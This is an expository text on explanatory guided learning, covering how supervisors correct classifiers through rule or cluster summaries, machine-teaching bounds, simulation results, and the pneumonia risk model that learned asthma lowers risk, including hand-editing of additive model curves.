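The supervisor needs a good deal of knowledge to find mistakes this way. All 1,029 points under the last rule appear as blue because the software labels them by the rule, so a supervisor who didn't know about the other red clusters would find the summary reasonable. The summary removes the bias that comes from the software's choice of examples, but it can't supply knowledge the supervisor lacks.

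### Scanning cases or judging rules

A supervisor can search for mistakes in two ways. One is to go through the examples, grouped by rule, and point out any with the wrong label. The other is to read the rules, find a bad one and supply a counterexample.

The hepatitis rule quoted earlier predicts death for patients aged 39 to 48 with a high alkaline phosphatase reading. A doctor checking individual cases would look through the patients in this group, all marked "die", for one who lived. A doctor judging the rule might instead ask why a patient of 44 should be in more danger than one of 52 with the same reading. If there is no good answer, the doctor supplies an example of a patient who fits the rule but survived, either remembered or made up.

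Judging rules can be much faster than scanning examples. In Popordanoska and colleagues' experiments, a summary usually had 5 to 30 rules, while there were hundreds or thousands of examples. This advantage disappears if each rule takes a long time to understand. Judging rules also requires more expertise than scanning, which only requires the supervisor to recognise a wrong label.

The hepatitis example also has a problem that the red and blue points don't, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. If nine in ten patients in the group died, the rule would be good, but the tenth patient would still be a counterexample. A doctor who kept adding survivors would make the group look safer than it is. Asking for an example where the explanation is wrong works best when the input determines the correct label, as with a photograph of a dog.

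### The link to machine teaching

Machine teaching is the study of how few examples a teacher needs to lead a learner to a target classifier. A teaching set is a set of examples that rules out every other classifier the learner could choose. *Teaching a black-box learner*, by Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, gives the example of a learner that places a threshold on a line and labels everything to the right of it 1. Two examples, one just to each side of the correct threshold, are enough, however many points there are. But the teacher can choose those two only if they know that the learner uses thresholds.

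A teacher who neither knows how the learner works nor sees its answers may have to label every point. Suppose the correct label is 0 everywhere, but the learner can make an exception for one particular point. The teacher doesn't know which point it is, so any point they leave out could be the exception. A teacher who can see the learner's current answers would spot the exception and correct it with one example.

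Dasgupta and colleagues turn this into a general procedure:

- Every point starts with a small weight and a random threshold of its own.
- In each round, the teacher compares the learner's answers with the truth on all points. The teacher then repeatedly doubles the weights of the misclassified points until those weights add up to at least 1.
- When a point's weight passes its threshold, the teacher gives it to the learner as an example.

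Points that the learner keeps getting wrong are therefore the most likely to become examples. Let t be the size of the smallest teaching set, |X| the number of points and |H| the number of classifiers the learner could produce. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure ends within t·log₂(2|X|) rounds. The expected number of examples is at most

(1 + t·log₂(2|X|)) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For a threshold among 1,000 points, with t = 2, |H| = 1,001 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 227 examples, far more than the ideal two. For a million points it is about 721, so the bound is loose but grows very slowly with the number of points.

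The teacher must know the learner's answer on every point in every round. A classifier can supply these answers, but no person could check them all. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore replace the classifier h and the correct classifier h* with their summaries, g and g*, and the teacher continues until g matches g*. Because summaries are simpler than classifiers, the teacher should need fewer rounds and fewer examples according to the same formula.

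The price is a possible error in the final model. Let L(a, b) be the share of inputs on which a and b disagree. Then

L(h, h*) ≤ L(h, g) + L(g, g*) + L(g*, h*).

If h and h* give different answers on some input, then h and g, g and g*, or g* and h* must also differ on that input. By the triangle inequality, the disagreement between h and h* is therefore at most the sum of the disagreements within those three pairs. When the teacher finishes, the disagreement between g and g* is zero. Each of the other two is at most ρ, the worst disagreement between any classifier the learner could produce and its summary. The final model therefore disagrees with the truth on at most a fraction 2ρ of all inputs.

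Because ρ is a worst case over all possible classifiers, it can be much larger than the disagreement measured for one trained model. A very flexible learner could produce a pattern like a fine checkerboard, which a short rule list can match little better than guessing would. Then ρ is close to 0.5 and the bound is almost useless. The proof also assumes that the learner fits every example it receives and can represent a classifier whose summary is g*. In practice, a single correction may have no effect on a real model. *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) drops the corresponding assumption about representation for teaching without summaries. It studies learners that can't represent the correct classifier, so the teacher can only aim for the best available approximation.

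### What can stay hidden when nothing is left to correct

If every summary agrees with its model on at least 95% of inputs, so that ρ = 0.05, the bound allows errors on 10% of inputs, or 104 of the 1,041 red and blue points. A classifier that labels every point blue makes only 100 errors, so the bound alone doesn't rule out a final model that has found none of the red clusters.

The teacher in the proof can also stop before the model has learned every cluster. Suppose a summary has room for only 13 red clusters. The target summary g* then leaves out 12 red clusters containing 48 points in total, or 4.6% of the data, which is within the 5% limit. Once the model has learned the other 13, its summary matches the target and the teacher stops, although the model still confidently labels the 48 omitted points blue.

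A human supervisor can do better because they compare the summary with everything they know, not with a shortened version of the truth. A supervisor who knows about all 25 clusters would still object to "otherwise blue". But they can miss an error that the summary doesn't show. If the summary is right about every point but matches the model on only 95% of them, the model must be wrong on the remaining 5%, or about 52 points. These could be 13 pockets of four blue points that the model labels red, each too small to have its own rule in the summary.

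When a supervisor finds nothing left to correct, it is therefore worth measuring the summary's fidelity, preferably rule by rule.

### Reducing the effort

Popordanoska and colleagues say the method's main drawbacks are the effort of reading global explanations and the computing time needed to produce them. They also warn that a supervisor may misunderstand the summary. They think the effort is justified when overestimating a bad model would have serious consequences. They add that people also make mistakes in plain labelling, and that local explanations can misdescribe a model too.

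Teso and Kersting (2018) note in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* that a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training and may draw a person's attention to irrelevant details. They suggest holding explanations back for the first few rounds. The same advice could apply to global explanations, although a crude early summary also has the most obvious mistakes to correct.

Popordanoska and colleagues propose limiting the summary to regions where errors have serious consequences. They also propose starting with a few coarse rules and letting the supervisor zoom in on any that look suspicious. Zooming in would make the summary match the model more closely in those places, but the supervisor has to find a coarse rule suspicious first. The rule "everything in the left half is blue" would alert somebody who knows about the red clusters, but the supervisor may see no reason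 to look closer at a rule that is right about most of its cases.

They also suggest alternating explanatory guided learning with machine-chosen queries. The software would normally ask the questions, and would show a global explanation at fixed intervals, when the supervisor asks for one, or when new answers stop changing the model. The model may stop changing because the software keeps querying regions the model already handles, because the supervisor has misunderstood the model, or because the model is finished, in which case the explanation would serve as a final check. Popordanoska and colleagues left testing such mixtures to later research. But they rule out showing a global explanation while the software keeps choosing every query, because the queries would keep missing the same regions.

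### What later work took up

Much of the later work on rules lets people edit them instead of supplying counterexamples. In the 2023 overview by Teso and colleagues, explanatory guided learning is the only method listed that combines a global explanation with counterexamples. Overlay stores a person's edited rules alongside the model and applies them to its predictions without retraining. It works for small changes, but results get worse as the edited rules differ more from the model's behaviour. FROTE, which worked better for larger changes, generates artificial training examples that follow the edited rules and retrains the model on them. Editing one clause can affect many cases at once, which a single counterexample may not. But the supervisor has to know the correct rule to edit it, while giving a counterexample only requires knowing that the current rule is wrong.

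Nguyen and Ghose (2023) argue in *Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?* that choosing new training data after looking at explanations is a form of active learning in which a person is part of the selection method. They approximate that person's role mathematically so that researchers can compare this approach with standard selection methods. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the approximation, since a real supervisor may notice different things.

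*Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024) also mixes two kinds of question, using a method that asks an expert about single examples and about automatically extracted rules. When the expert approves a rule, every example it covers gets a provisional label, so a few approvals can label a large dataset. But the software still chooses the questions, which explanatory guided learning was meant to avoid.

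Popordanoska and colleagues also called for search tools to help supervisors explore a summary. *GLARE* (2026) describes such a tool for image models, whose global explanations can run to thousands of rules. The tool treats the explanation as a database and translates plain-language questions into queries. For a model that classifies scenes, a supervisor could ask for all the rules that identify a bedroom without mentioning a bed. A broad question like this might reveal a mistake nobody had anticipated, while a question about one particular object would mostly test a suspicion the supervisor already had.

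## Explanatory guided learning in simulation: what the results show

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso tested their loop twice in 2020, first with clusters as the summary and then with rules. In both tests, a computer program simulated the supervisor.

### Clusters as the summary

Popordanoska and colleagues ran the first test on the red and blue points described earlier. Training started with five labelled points, at least two of each colour, and the supervisor added one point per round. The summary had 10 clusters, too few to give each of the 25 red groups its own.

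In each round, the program found the cluster where the classifier made the most mistakes and supplied the correct label for the misclassified point closest to that cluster's prototype. When no mistakes were left, it supplied random points. The researchers compared this with active learning, random selection, and guided learning. They simulated guided learning by picking equal numbers of red and blue points at random.

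Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a classifier that labels every point blue is right 90% of the time. The researchers used F1, which combines precision P (the share of points labelled red that really are red) with recall R (the share of red points labelled red):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a classifier finds 60 of the 100 red points and also labels 20 blue points red. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67. The all-blue classifier finds no red points, so its F1 is 0.

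The cluster-based prototype beat the other methods by a wide margin. By the time the program ran out of mistakes to report, the classifier did as well as one trained on all the data. Active learning found only some of the red clusters within the same budget. Guided learning supplied too few blue points near the red clusters, so the classifier set the borders of those clusters too wide and labelled many blue points red.

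Popordanoska and colleagues called this an initial evaluation and said the method still needed testing on real data, with better summaries such as rules.

### Rules as the summary

In their second paper, Popordanoska and colleagues used rules and added real datasets, including iris (measurements of flowers), wine, and banknote (genuine and forged banknotes). Each method could make 100 queries. On the synthetic points, they report an F1 of 0.70 for explanatory guided learning and 0.47 to 0.55 for the other methods. They describe the lead as almost 20%, but the table shows a lead of 15 points over the best of the other methods and 23 over the weakest.

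The researchers also made versions of the datasets with heavily weighted hidden errors. They divided the data into 100 clusters, changed the labels in 10 of them, and gave each example in those 10 a weight of 25. If the clusters were equal in size, those 10 would contain a tenth of the examples but carry 74% of the total weight. A classifier trained without examples from a changed cluster would probably give it the same label as the surrounding data and be wrong with high confidence.

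Explanatory guided learning had the best F1, or tied for it, in 16 of 31 comparisons. It lost on banknote with the injected errors, for example, scoring 0.77 to a rival's 0.85. This is a respectable record against several rivals, but it doesn't show a general advantage. The synthetic data suits the method unusually well, because the rare class in that data lies in many small clusters that a classifier can miss completely.

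The injected errors also make the test hard to apply to people. A genuine banknote relabelled "forged" is still genuine, so an expert who saw the rule "notes like these are genuine" would rightly agree with it. Only somebody with access to the changed labels could object.

### How the simulated supervisor picks a rule

In the second paper, the program gives each rule an error score, e = 1 − F1, where F1 measures how well the rule matches the true labels. It then picks a rule at random, with higher probabilities for worse rules. The formula is a softmax, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities:

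P(rule i) = exp(θeᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θeⱼ).

The number θ represents the supervisor's attention. At θ = 0, every rule is equally likely, and as θ grows, the program picks the worst rule more and more reliably. Popordanoska and colleagues used values of 1, 10 and 100. For three rules with error scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the probabilities are:

| Attention | Rule with error 0.1 | Rule with error 0.3 | Rule with error 0.6 |
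|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 25.8% | 31.6% | 42.6% |
| θ = 10 | 0.6% | 4.7% | 94.6% |
| θ = 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

A longer summary makes the task harder for an inattentive supervisor. Suppose a summary has 30 rules, one with an error score of 0.6 and the rest with 0.1. At θ = 1, the program picks the bad rule 5% of the time, only slightly above the 3% expected by chance. At θ = 10, it still picks the bad rule 84% of the time.

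The first paper used the same formula but replaced e with the number of mistakes in each cluster, so the same θ has a quite different effect. If one cluster has five more mistakes than another, θ = 1 makes the simulated supervisor 148 times as likely to pick it. Error scores range only from 0 to 1, so at θ = 1 the supervisor is at most 2.7 times as likely to pick the worst possible rule as a perfect one. In the cluster test, the method still brought large gains at θ = 1 and θ = 0.1. At 0.1, five extra mistakes make the supervisor only 1.6 times as likely to pick a cluster, so it didn't need to find the worst region every time.

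### What the program did not have to do

The program calculates the error scores from the true labels. A person would have to judge from their own knowledge that a rule is wrong, which is the step most in doubt. A low θ makes the program less selective about which rule it picks, but that is a mild failure. In the cluster test, even the least attentive simulated supervisor, which picked a cluster at random, then supplied a point that the classifier had got wrong. A person who didn't understand the summary could easily supply an example the classifier already classified correctly, or decide that nothing was wrong.

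The program in the cluster test also did not use the labels or descriptions in the summary, only the grouping of the points and a list of the classifier's mistakes.

People can also object to correct rules. In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), 14 students wrote and edited decision rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even when a suggested rule was more accurate. One said that the more she thought about accuracy, the less she used logic. A supervisor with this preference might spend many rounds objecting to good rules, whereas the simulated supervisor never supplies a wrong label.

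The experiments also lack a comparison that could show how much the summary contributes. The simulated guided learner picks examples by class, with no information about the classifier's mistakes, while the simulated supervisor has both the mistakes and a summary. A fairer baseline would pick at random from the mistakes, without a summary.

That rival, who picks only mistakes, could do very well. Take the earlier case of a classifier that recognises 20 of the 25 red clusters, and suppose it labels all the blue points correctly. A guided learner picks a red point every second time, and one red point in five comes from a missing cluster, so one pick in ten comes from a missing cluster. All of the rival's picks would. Explanatory guided learning's lead over guided learning may therefore come mostly from access to the mistakes. The summary could still help by spreading the examples over different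 regions, but these experiments can't separate the two effects.

The simulations show that a steady supply of well-spread mistakes can repair a classifier that active learning leaves stuck. Attenberg and colleagues had warned that training on a model's biggest errors can damage it, but on the synthetic points the classifier still matched one trained on everything. The simulations also show that an imperfect choice of regions can supply these mistakes. They don't show whether a person with a summary could do so.

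### A simulated reader with less information

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) bring a simulation closer to a person's position by training a program on exactly what study participants would see. They train another program on the same material without the explanation and compare the two. If the explanation doesn't help the program, it probably contains little that would help a person.

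One test used a planted data fault. In some datasets, 10% of the people with incomes above $50,000 had their age replaced by the average, 38. The program had to determine whether a model's training data contained this fault from the model's predictions on 1,000 cases, with or without explanations. It was right 67.3% of the time with the predictions alone. With explanations, it was right 100% of the time, whether they came from an additive model of the kind described earlier or from SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs.

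The researchers then gave the task to workers on Mechanical Turk, 20 for each kind of explanation. The workers were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP, 64.4% with the additive model and 40.7% with predictions alone. The simulation had correctly predicted which explanations would help, but it greatly overestimated how well people would use them. The workers had practised on 15 examples with feedback, so they knew what kind of answer to look for. Finding an unanticipated mistake would probably be harder.

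The program that stands in for the supervisor in explanatory guided learning has a bigger advantage than this one, because it already has the answers and doesn't have to infer anything from the summary.

### Why the narrative bias scores say little

Popordanoska and colleagues also report each method's narrative bias, measured as F1 on the chosen examples minus overall F1. A positive value means the examples oversell the classifier. This sign convention is the reverse of the one in their loss formula.

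The simulated supervisor supplies a mistake in every round while any remain. A classifier's F1 on a set of only its own mistakes is 0, so its narrative bias is 0 minus its overall F1. A classifier with an overall F1 of 0.70 would get −0.70, and a better one with 0.90 would get −0.90. The published table fits this pattern in 20 of its 31 rows, where the narrative bias of explanatory guided learning is within 0.01 of −F1. In those rows, narrative bias gives no information beyond the F1 reported next to it. Any supervisor who reported only mistakes would produce the same pattern, with or without a summary.

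Taken literally, the score of −0.70 means the classifier looked far worse than it was. Someone who judged it only by the examples in the loop might reject a good classifier. In practice the supervisor would also see the summary, which describes the regions where the classifier is right, but the score doesn't account for the summary.

Some of the other values are impossible as described. F1 lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between two F1 scores can't exceed 1, but the values in the rows with injected errors go up to 17.89. Explanatory guided learning itself has 4.04 on iris and 2.15 on wine. The paper's supplement doesn't explain these values. The weight of 25 on the injected errors may be the cause. If the researchers multiplied each example's score by its weight and then divided by the number of examples, the average could go as high as 25, and these values would be on a different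 scale from the rest of the table.

This matters because the injected errors are the hidden, serious mistakes the method is meant to expose. The argument that a summary of the whole model should reduce overselling is still reasonable, but it is based on the design of the loop, and the scores do little to support it.

### Later studies with people

Teso and colleagues acknowledge in their overview that many recent studies in this field simulate the user, and say that extensive user studies are still needed before real-world deployment. No published study appears to have had people carry out the whole explanatory guided learning procedure, though a few later experiments cover parts of it.

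*AIMEE* (2023) presents a tool that lets developers read and edit a model through rules. In two studies with 23 participants in total, people interpreted the rules correctly. This supports the assumption that a supervisor can understand a rule list, although someone can understand a rule without noticing that it is false.

The main experiment in *Editable XAI* comes closer. It gave 43 students a decision tree that approximated a neural network. One group could only read the tree, a second could edit it, and a third could edit it with automatic suggestions. The researchers had trained the network on one part of the data and gave the students a guideline rule drawn from another part, so the rule initially conflicted with the network. On data that followed the guideline, the final models were 49.5% accurate in the first group, 71.4% in the second and 75.7% in the third, although the overall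 difference between groups was not statistically significant. On data like the network's training data, the first group's unedited models were 78.9% accurate, compared with 59.8% for the second group's models and 69.9% for the third's.

Editing therefore moved the model towards what the students had been told, but made it considerably worse elsewhere. Because the guideline told them what the model should do, the result is evidence about correcting a model, not about discovering an unanticipated mistake. One hint of discovery came from a student who could read the tree but not edit it, and who complained that extra bedrooms lowered the predicted price of a house, when "logically it should be high".

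*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, a larger study by Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues which Teso also worked on, cites the 2020 work on narrative bias as part of its motivation. Its two experiments had 713 participants, who saw blurred photographs with a box where a fictitious model had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% between the two halves of the session for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. Afterwards, the three groups gave the model almost identical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness.

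This somewhat supports weighting every round equally, as the narrative bias formula does. It also counts against the idea that people mainly remember the last few rounds, an idea that could explain the results of Teso and Kersting's small study. But all the groups saw the same images, and the boxes were right equally often overall. The experiment therefore didn't test narrative bias, which arises when the software leaves out the cases where the model fails. It also didn't show anyone a summary of the whole model.

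### An experiment that would test the summary

A direct test would use a subject that participants know well, such as film reviews or pets. The researchers would leave one group of examples out of the training data, as Lakkaraju and colleagues did with black and white dogs, and keep all the labels true. Participants would hear nothing about the gap. They would have equal time to find examples that the classifier gets wrong, in one of four conditions:

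- a description of the categories only, as in guided learning;
- the classifier's answer and confidence for any example they try, as in Beat the Machine;
- the same answers, plus rules that summarise the classifier;
- the same answers, plus rules taken from a different classifier.

Comparing the second and third conditions would show whether the summary helps people who can already learn by trial and error. The fourth condition would show whether people need the right rules, or whether any list of rules makes them search more widely.

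The main measure should be the number of separate regions where participants find confident mistakes, since ten similar reviews may reveal only one fault. The researchers should also count how often participants object to a correct rule. Each participant would estimate the classifier's accuracy before finishing, and the gap between that estimate and the true accuracy would directly measure overselling. To check whether the corrections worked, the researchers would retrain the classifier on each participant's examples and test it on new cases from inside and outside the missing group.

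It would be sensible to run the simulation by Chen, Johnson and colleagues on the same rules before testing people. If a program trained on the rules can't identify which group is missing, the rules may not reveal the gap, and a poor result from people would be weak evidence of how well they read rules.

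## The pneumonia risk model that learned asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s, a team of American researchers happened to find an unanticipated mistake by reading a model's rules. To reduce the cost of treating pneumonia, they wanted a model that would predict each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and let the others recover at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and reexamines the data with a newer kind of model.

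Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. Their AUC was 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor.) The project also tested a program that learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but readable. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) quotes a rule that assigns low risk to patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. On one of the datasets, the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

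Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question this rule. The team asked the project's doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. They explained that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek care early, and that hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. This treatment was effective enough that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

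Suppose that 20% of asthma patients would die without intensive care but only 8% die with it, while 11% of other patients die. The records would contain only the 8% and 11% death rates. The models used findings from admission but no information about later treatment, so they counted asthma itself as protective. A hospital that followed such a model might send asthma patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk of death.

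The team assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have removed it, for example by retraining without the asthma feature or without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team shelved the networks and chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could simply change its weight for asthma.

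The rule list was a separate model trained on the same records as the networks, not a surrogate fitted to their outputs. It could therefore reveal a problem in the data that the networks had probably learned too, but not a mistake that only the networks made.

### Reading an additive model with pairwise terms

Caruana and colleagues later trained a glass-box model on 14,199 pneumonia patients, each described by 46 features. It extends the additive model described earlier with terms for pairs of inputs:

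log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is the constant, and the fⱼ are the single-input curves. Each fᵢⱼ is a surface over two inputs, which a person can view as a heat map. The left side is the log odds of death, so a term that adds 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The researchers built the curves from many small decision trees. After fitting the single-input curves, they ranked all 1,035 pairs of inputs by how well each explained the remaining error, and kept the best 10. The final model had 56 terms. They repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data and drew error bars to show how much each curve varied.

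Each curve is shifted to average zero over the training patients, so a score above zero raises a patient's risk and one below zero lowers it. The curve for age stays at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at around 70, and reaches +0.35 at 86. About 11% of the patients died, which corresponds to a β₀ of about −2.1. If all the other terms are zero, an 86-year-old has a total score of −2.1 + 0.35 = −1.75, or a 15% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point and raises the risk to 32%. The same fever gives a 40-year-old a risk of 20%.

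The pairwise term for age and cancer falls with age among patients with cancer but rises with age among other patients. A curve for age alone averages over such differences and can hide them.

A person can remove a term by setting its curve to zero everywhere. This leaves the average score unchanged because the curve already averaged zero. The person can also redraw the curve, for instance to give asthma a positive score. But they can't work out from the records how large that score should be, because the records don't show how asthma patients would have fared at home.

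On 4,352 test patients, the model's AUC was 0.858. The additive model without pairs scored 0.854, boosted trees 0.849, random forests 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843. These differences are small, but the team got a model people could read without giving up accuracy on this dataset.

### What else the curves revealed

Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care also explained the lung disease and chest pain effects, and recommended further investigation before anyone edited these terms.

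Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, measured the effects on the same data. After adjusting for the other recorded risk factors, they found that the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma, and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, asthma alone lowers the prediction to about 8%. In an additive model these reductions in the odds multiply, so a patient with all three conditions would get a prediction below 5% if the other terms stayed the same. Several suspicious terms together could easily move a patient across an admission threshold, even if each may look harmless alone.

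Caruana reports that chest pain and heart disease also lowered risk in the newer model, but that the rule program had not learned rules about either. Someone who corrected the asthma rule in the 1990s and then trusted the networks would have missed these patterns. This supports the team's decision to shelve the networks, and it means a rule list with no other suspicious rules can still leave problems in the data undetected.

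The curve for heart rate revealed a different kind of fault. Risk was high at very low and very high rates, and flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no heart rates in that range, and that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues had already explained why in a note to the list of variables in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997). The database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. If a hospital entered a real heart rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve for which it had no patient data. Coding normal rates as zero, as the database did, would avoid this.

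Readers need different knowledge to catch each of these problems. Almost anyone would question the asthma rule, and a careful analyst might notice the odd shape of the heart-rate curve. Lengerich and colleagues also found that risk falls when creatinine, a substance measured in blood tests, rises above 5 mg/dL. That level indicates advanced kidney failure, so a doctor would find the drop suspicious, but most other readers would overlook it.

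### Why test data did not reveal the mistake

The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same kind of care. Asthma patients in the test set also survived more often, so a model that assigned them a low risk would score better than one that did not. Correcting the asthma term would therefore probably lower accuracy on the test set slightly.

The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk. One set of rules from the rule program met this target. It labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of them died. But all 1,521 had been in hospital, so the test could not show how many would have died at home. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged this limit.

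In 1997, Cooper and colleagues also stated the assumption behind the plan, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthma patients were probably an exception. The researchers knew in general terms that the assumption could fail before they used any model, and reading the rules showed them a group for which it might. A trial that assigned patients to home or hospital at random would provide the ideal data, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical because some severely ill patients would have to stay at home.

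Caruana argues that whether the pattern is a mistake depends on how people use the model. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the asthma term, because it makes the forecast more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it, because the hospital's decision would change the care that produced the pattern.

A simulated supervisor like those in the explanatory guided learning experiments, which checks rules against the recorded outcomes, would mark the asthma rule as correct. The doctors could object to it because they knew how hospitals treated these patients, information missing from the records.

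### Changing a curve by hand

GAM Changer lets people edit the curves of a generalized additive model (GAM) on screen. Wang, Kale and colleagues developed it with physicians and data scientists, and describe using it on the pneumonia model in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). A machine-learning researcher ran the program during a video call and made each edit after discussion with a physician and two other researchers.

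The predicted risk rose with age but plunged after 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The drop might have come from a few unusual cases, or people who live that long might really tend to recover well. Without strong evidence for the second explanation, the physicians feared that using the model would deprive very old patients of care. In one edit, the team set that part of the curve level with the risk of slightly younger patients.

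The program then recalculated the model's performance on a sample of 5,000 patients. Accuracy fell by 0.0004 because the model now wrongly predicted death for two of the 28 patients in the edited range. The program also showed that the edit affected women disproportionately, since more women than men reach that age.

The team deleted the asthma term, so that asthma neither raised nor lowered anyone's predicted risk. They called this a conservative edit and noted that one could argue for having asthma raise the predicted risk. If asthma patients are in more danger without treatment, the edited model still underestimates that danger, though by less than before.

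An earlier paper, *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), reports that the drop after age 100 also appears in a random forest and in XGBoost, a boosted-tree program. On the pneumonia data, the random forest had an AUC of 0.845 and XGBoost 0.850, against 0.853 for the additive model. The shared drop makes it more plausible that the neural networks of the 1990s had learned the asthma pattern, although nobody can check this by reading the networks.

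GAM Changer has several safeguards. After each edit, it updates the accuracy figures for all patients, those in the selected range, or a subgroup such as women. It also lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from the rest. Users can undo any edit, and the program records each one with the time and a note on the reason. Users must review and confirm every change before saving the model.

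Seven data scientists who had built additive models at work then tried the program for about an hour each, on a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. On average, they rated the program 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use, 5.9 for ease of understanding and 7.0 for enjoyment. These ratings suggest that the program is pleasant to use, but the study did not measure whether its users found faults or improved the model. The participants also had strong hints, because several of the tasks suggested to them named the curve to change and the direction to move it.

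They disagreed about one suggested task, which was to raise the repayment score of people with very little debt. Five of the seven thought the low score made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised it anyway, one because they didn't want the model to lower people's scores for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first.

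### Whether an expert's edit could make things worse

One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Another preferred to retrain the model until it learned the expected patterns because that seemed more objective. The concern is reasonable because an expert may hold a mistaken belief, and an edit would apply it to every future patient.

Wang and colleagues reply that people already change models in less visible ways. Several participants dropped features whose curves looked wrong, and the one who favoured retraining built many versions and chose those with the expected trends. Such choices also depend on the expert's beliefs and may leave no record for others to examine. But Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards cannot prevent harmful bias or deliberate manipulation, and call for guidelines and audits.

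Accuracy on the available data can't settle the dispute, because a correct edit to the asthma term should lower accuracy slightly, and a wrong edit to the age curve might too. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a drop in accuracy as a warning of a possible editing accident, and argue that the edited model should be judged by how it performs in its intended use.

In the meantime, their physicians preferred edits that err towards too much care. In a model that predicted which children should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the predicted risk dipped for body temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors delay treatment in this range while they wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down. The team flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate how sick these children were.

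This preference also has drawbacks. Caruana and colleagues point out that hospitals are dangerous for patients with weak immune systems, and that low-risk patients are safer at home. An edit that raises the predicted risk of everyone over 100 could send some of them to hospital unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues accept that the right balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on the task, and give prostate cancer screening as an example where false alarms do more harm.

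### Editing compared with retraining

A model retrained without the asthma feature can still learn part of the effect through other features. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes the remaining curves, because features are correlated. Wheezing, for example, is one of the 46 features and is probably more common among people with asthma.

A linear model shows how this works. Let a be the effect of asthma, w the effect of wheezing, and d the difference between the share of wheezing patients who have asthma and the share of other patients who do. If a researcher removes asthma and fits the model again, the new effect of wheezing is

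w′ = w + a · d.

A 20% reduction in the odds corresponds to a = −0.22. Suppose that 40% of wheezing patients have asthma, against 5% of the rest. Then d is 0.35, and the score for wheezing falls by about 0.08, so about a third of the asthma effect has moved to wheezing. (The formula is only approximate for a model of log odds.) The model now also underestimates the risk for wheezing patients without asthma, who may never have received the extra care. Caruana therefore recommends keeping such features during training and editing their effects afterwards.

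Editing the asthma curve by hand leaves the other curves unchanged, so they can't absorb its effect, but they may already include some of it. The original model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease, many of whom may also have asthma. Another feature counts each patient's diseases, including asthma, according to Cooper and colleagues. Setting the asthma curve to zero therefore doesn't make the prediction independent of asthma. Someone who edits one term should also check related features and any pairwise term that includes the edited one. The edit is also temporary, because a new model trained on similar records would learn the asthma pattern again.

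*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) offers a method in between. It lets a user request a curve with a certain shape, such as one that never falls, and then adjusts the whole model to fit the data as well as possible under that condition. In the paper's examples, which include data on diabetes and intensive care, the other curves changed only slightly. However, small changes to several related curves could still restore part of a removed effect.

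Researchers can also change what the model predicts. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used records of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient died, had a severe complication, or was initially admitted to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. An asthma patient whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure would now count as high risk, but one admitted as a precaution who recovered without complications would still count as low risk. A neural network again made the best predictions, and changing the target did not make it easier to understand.

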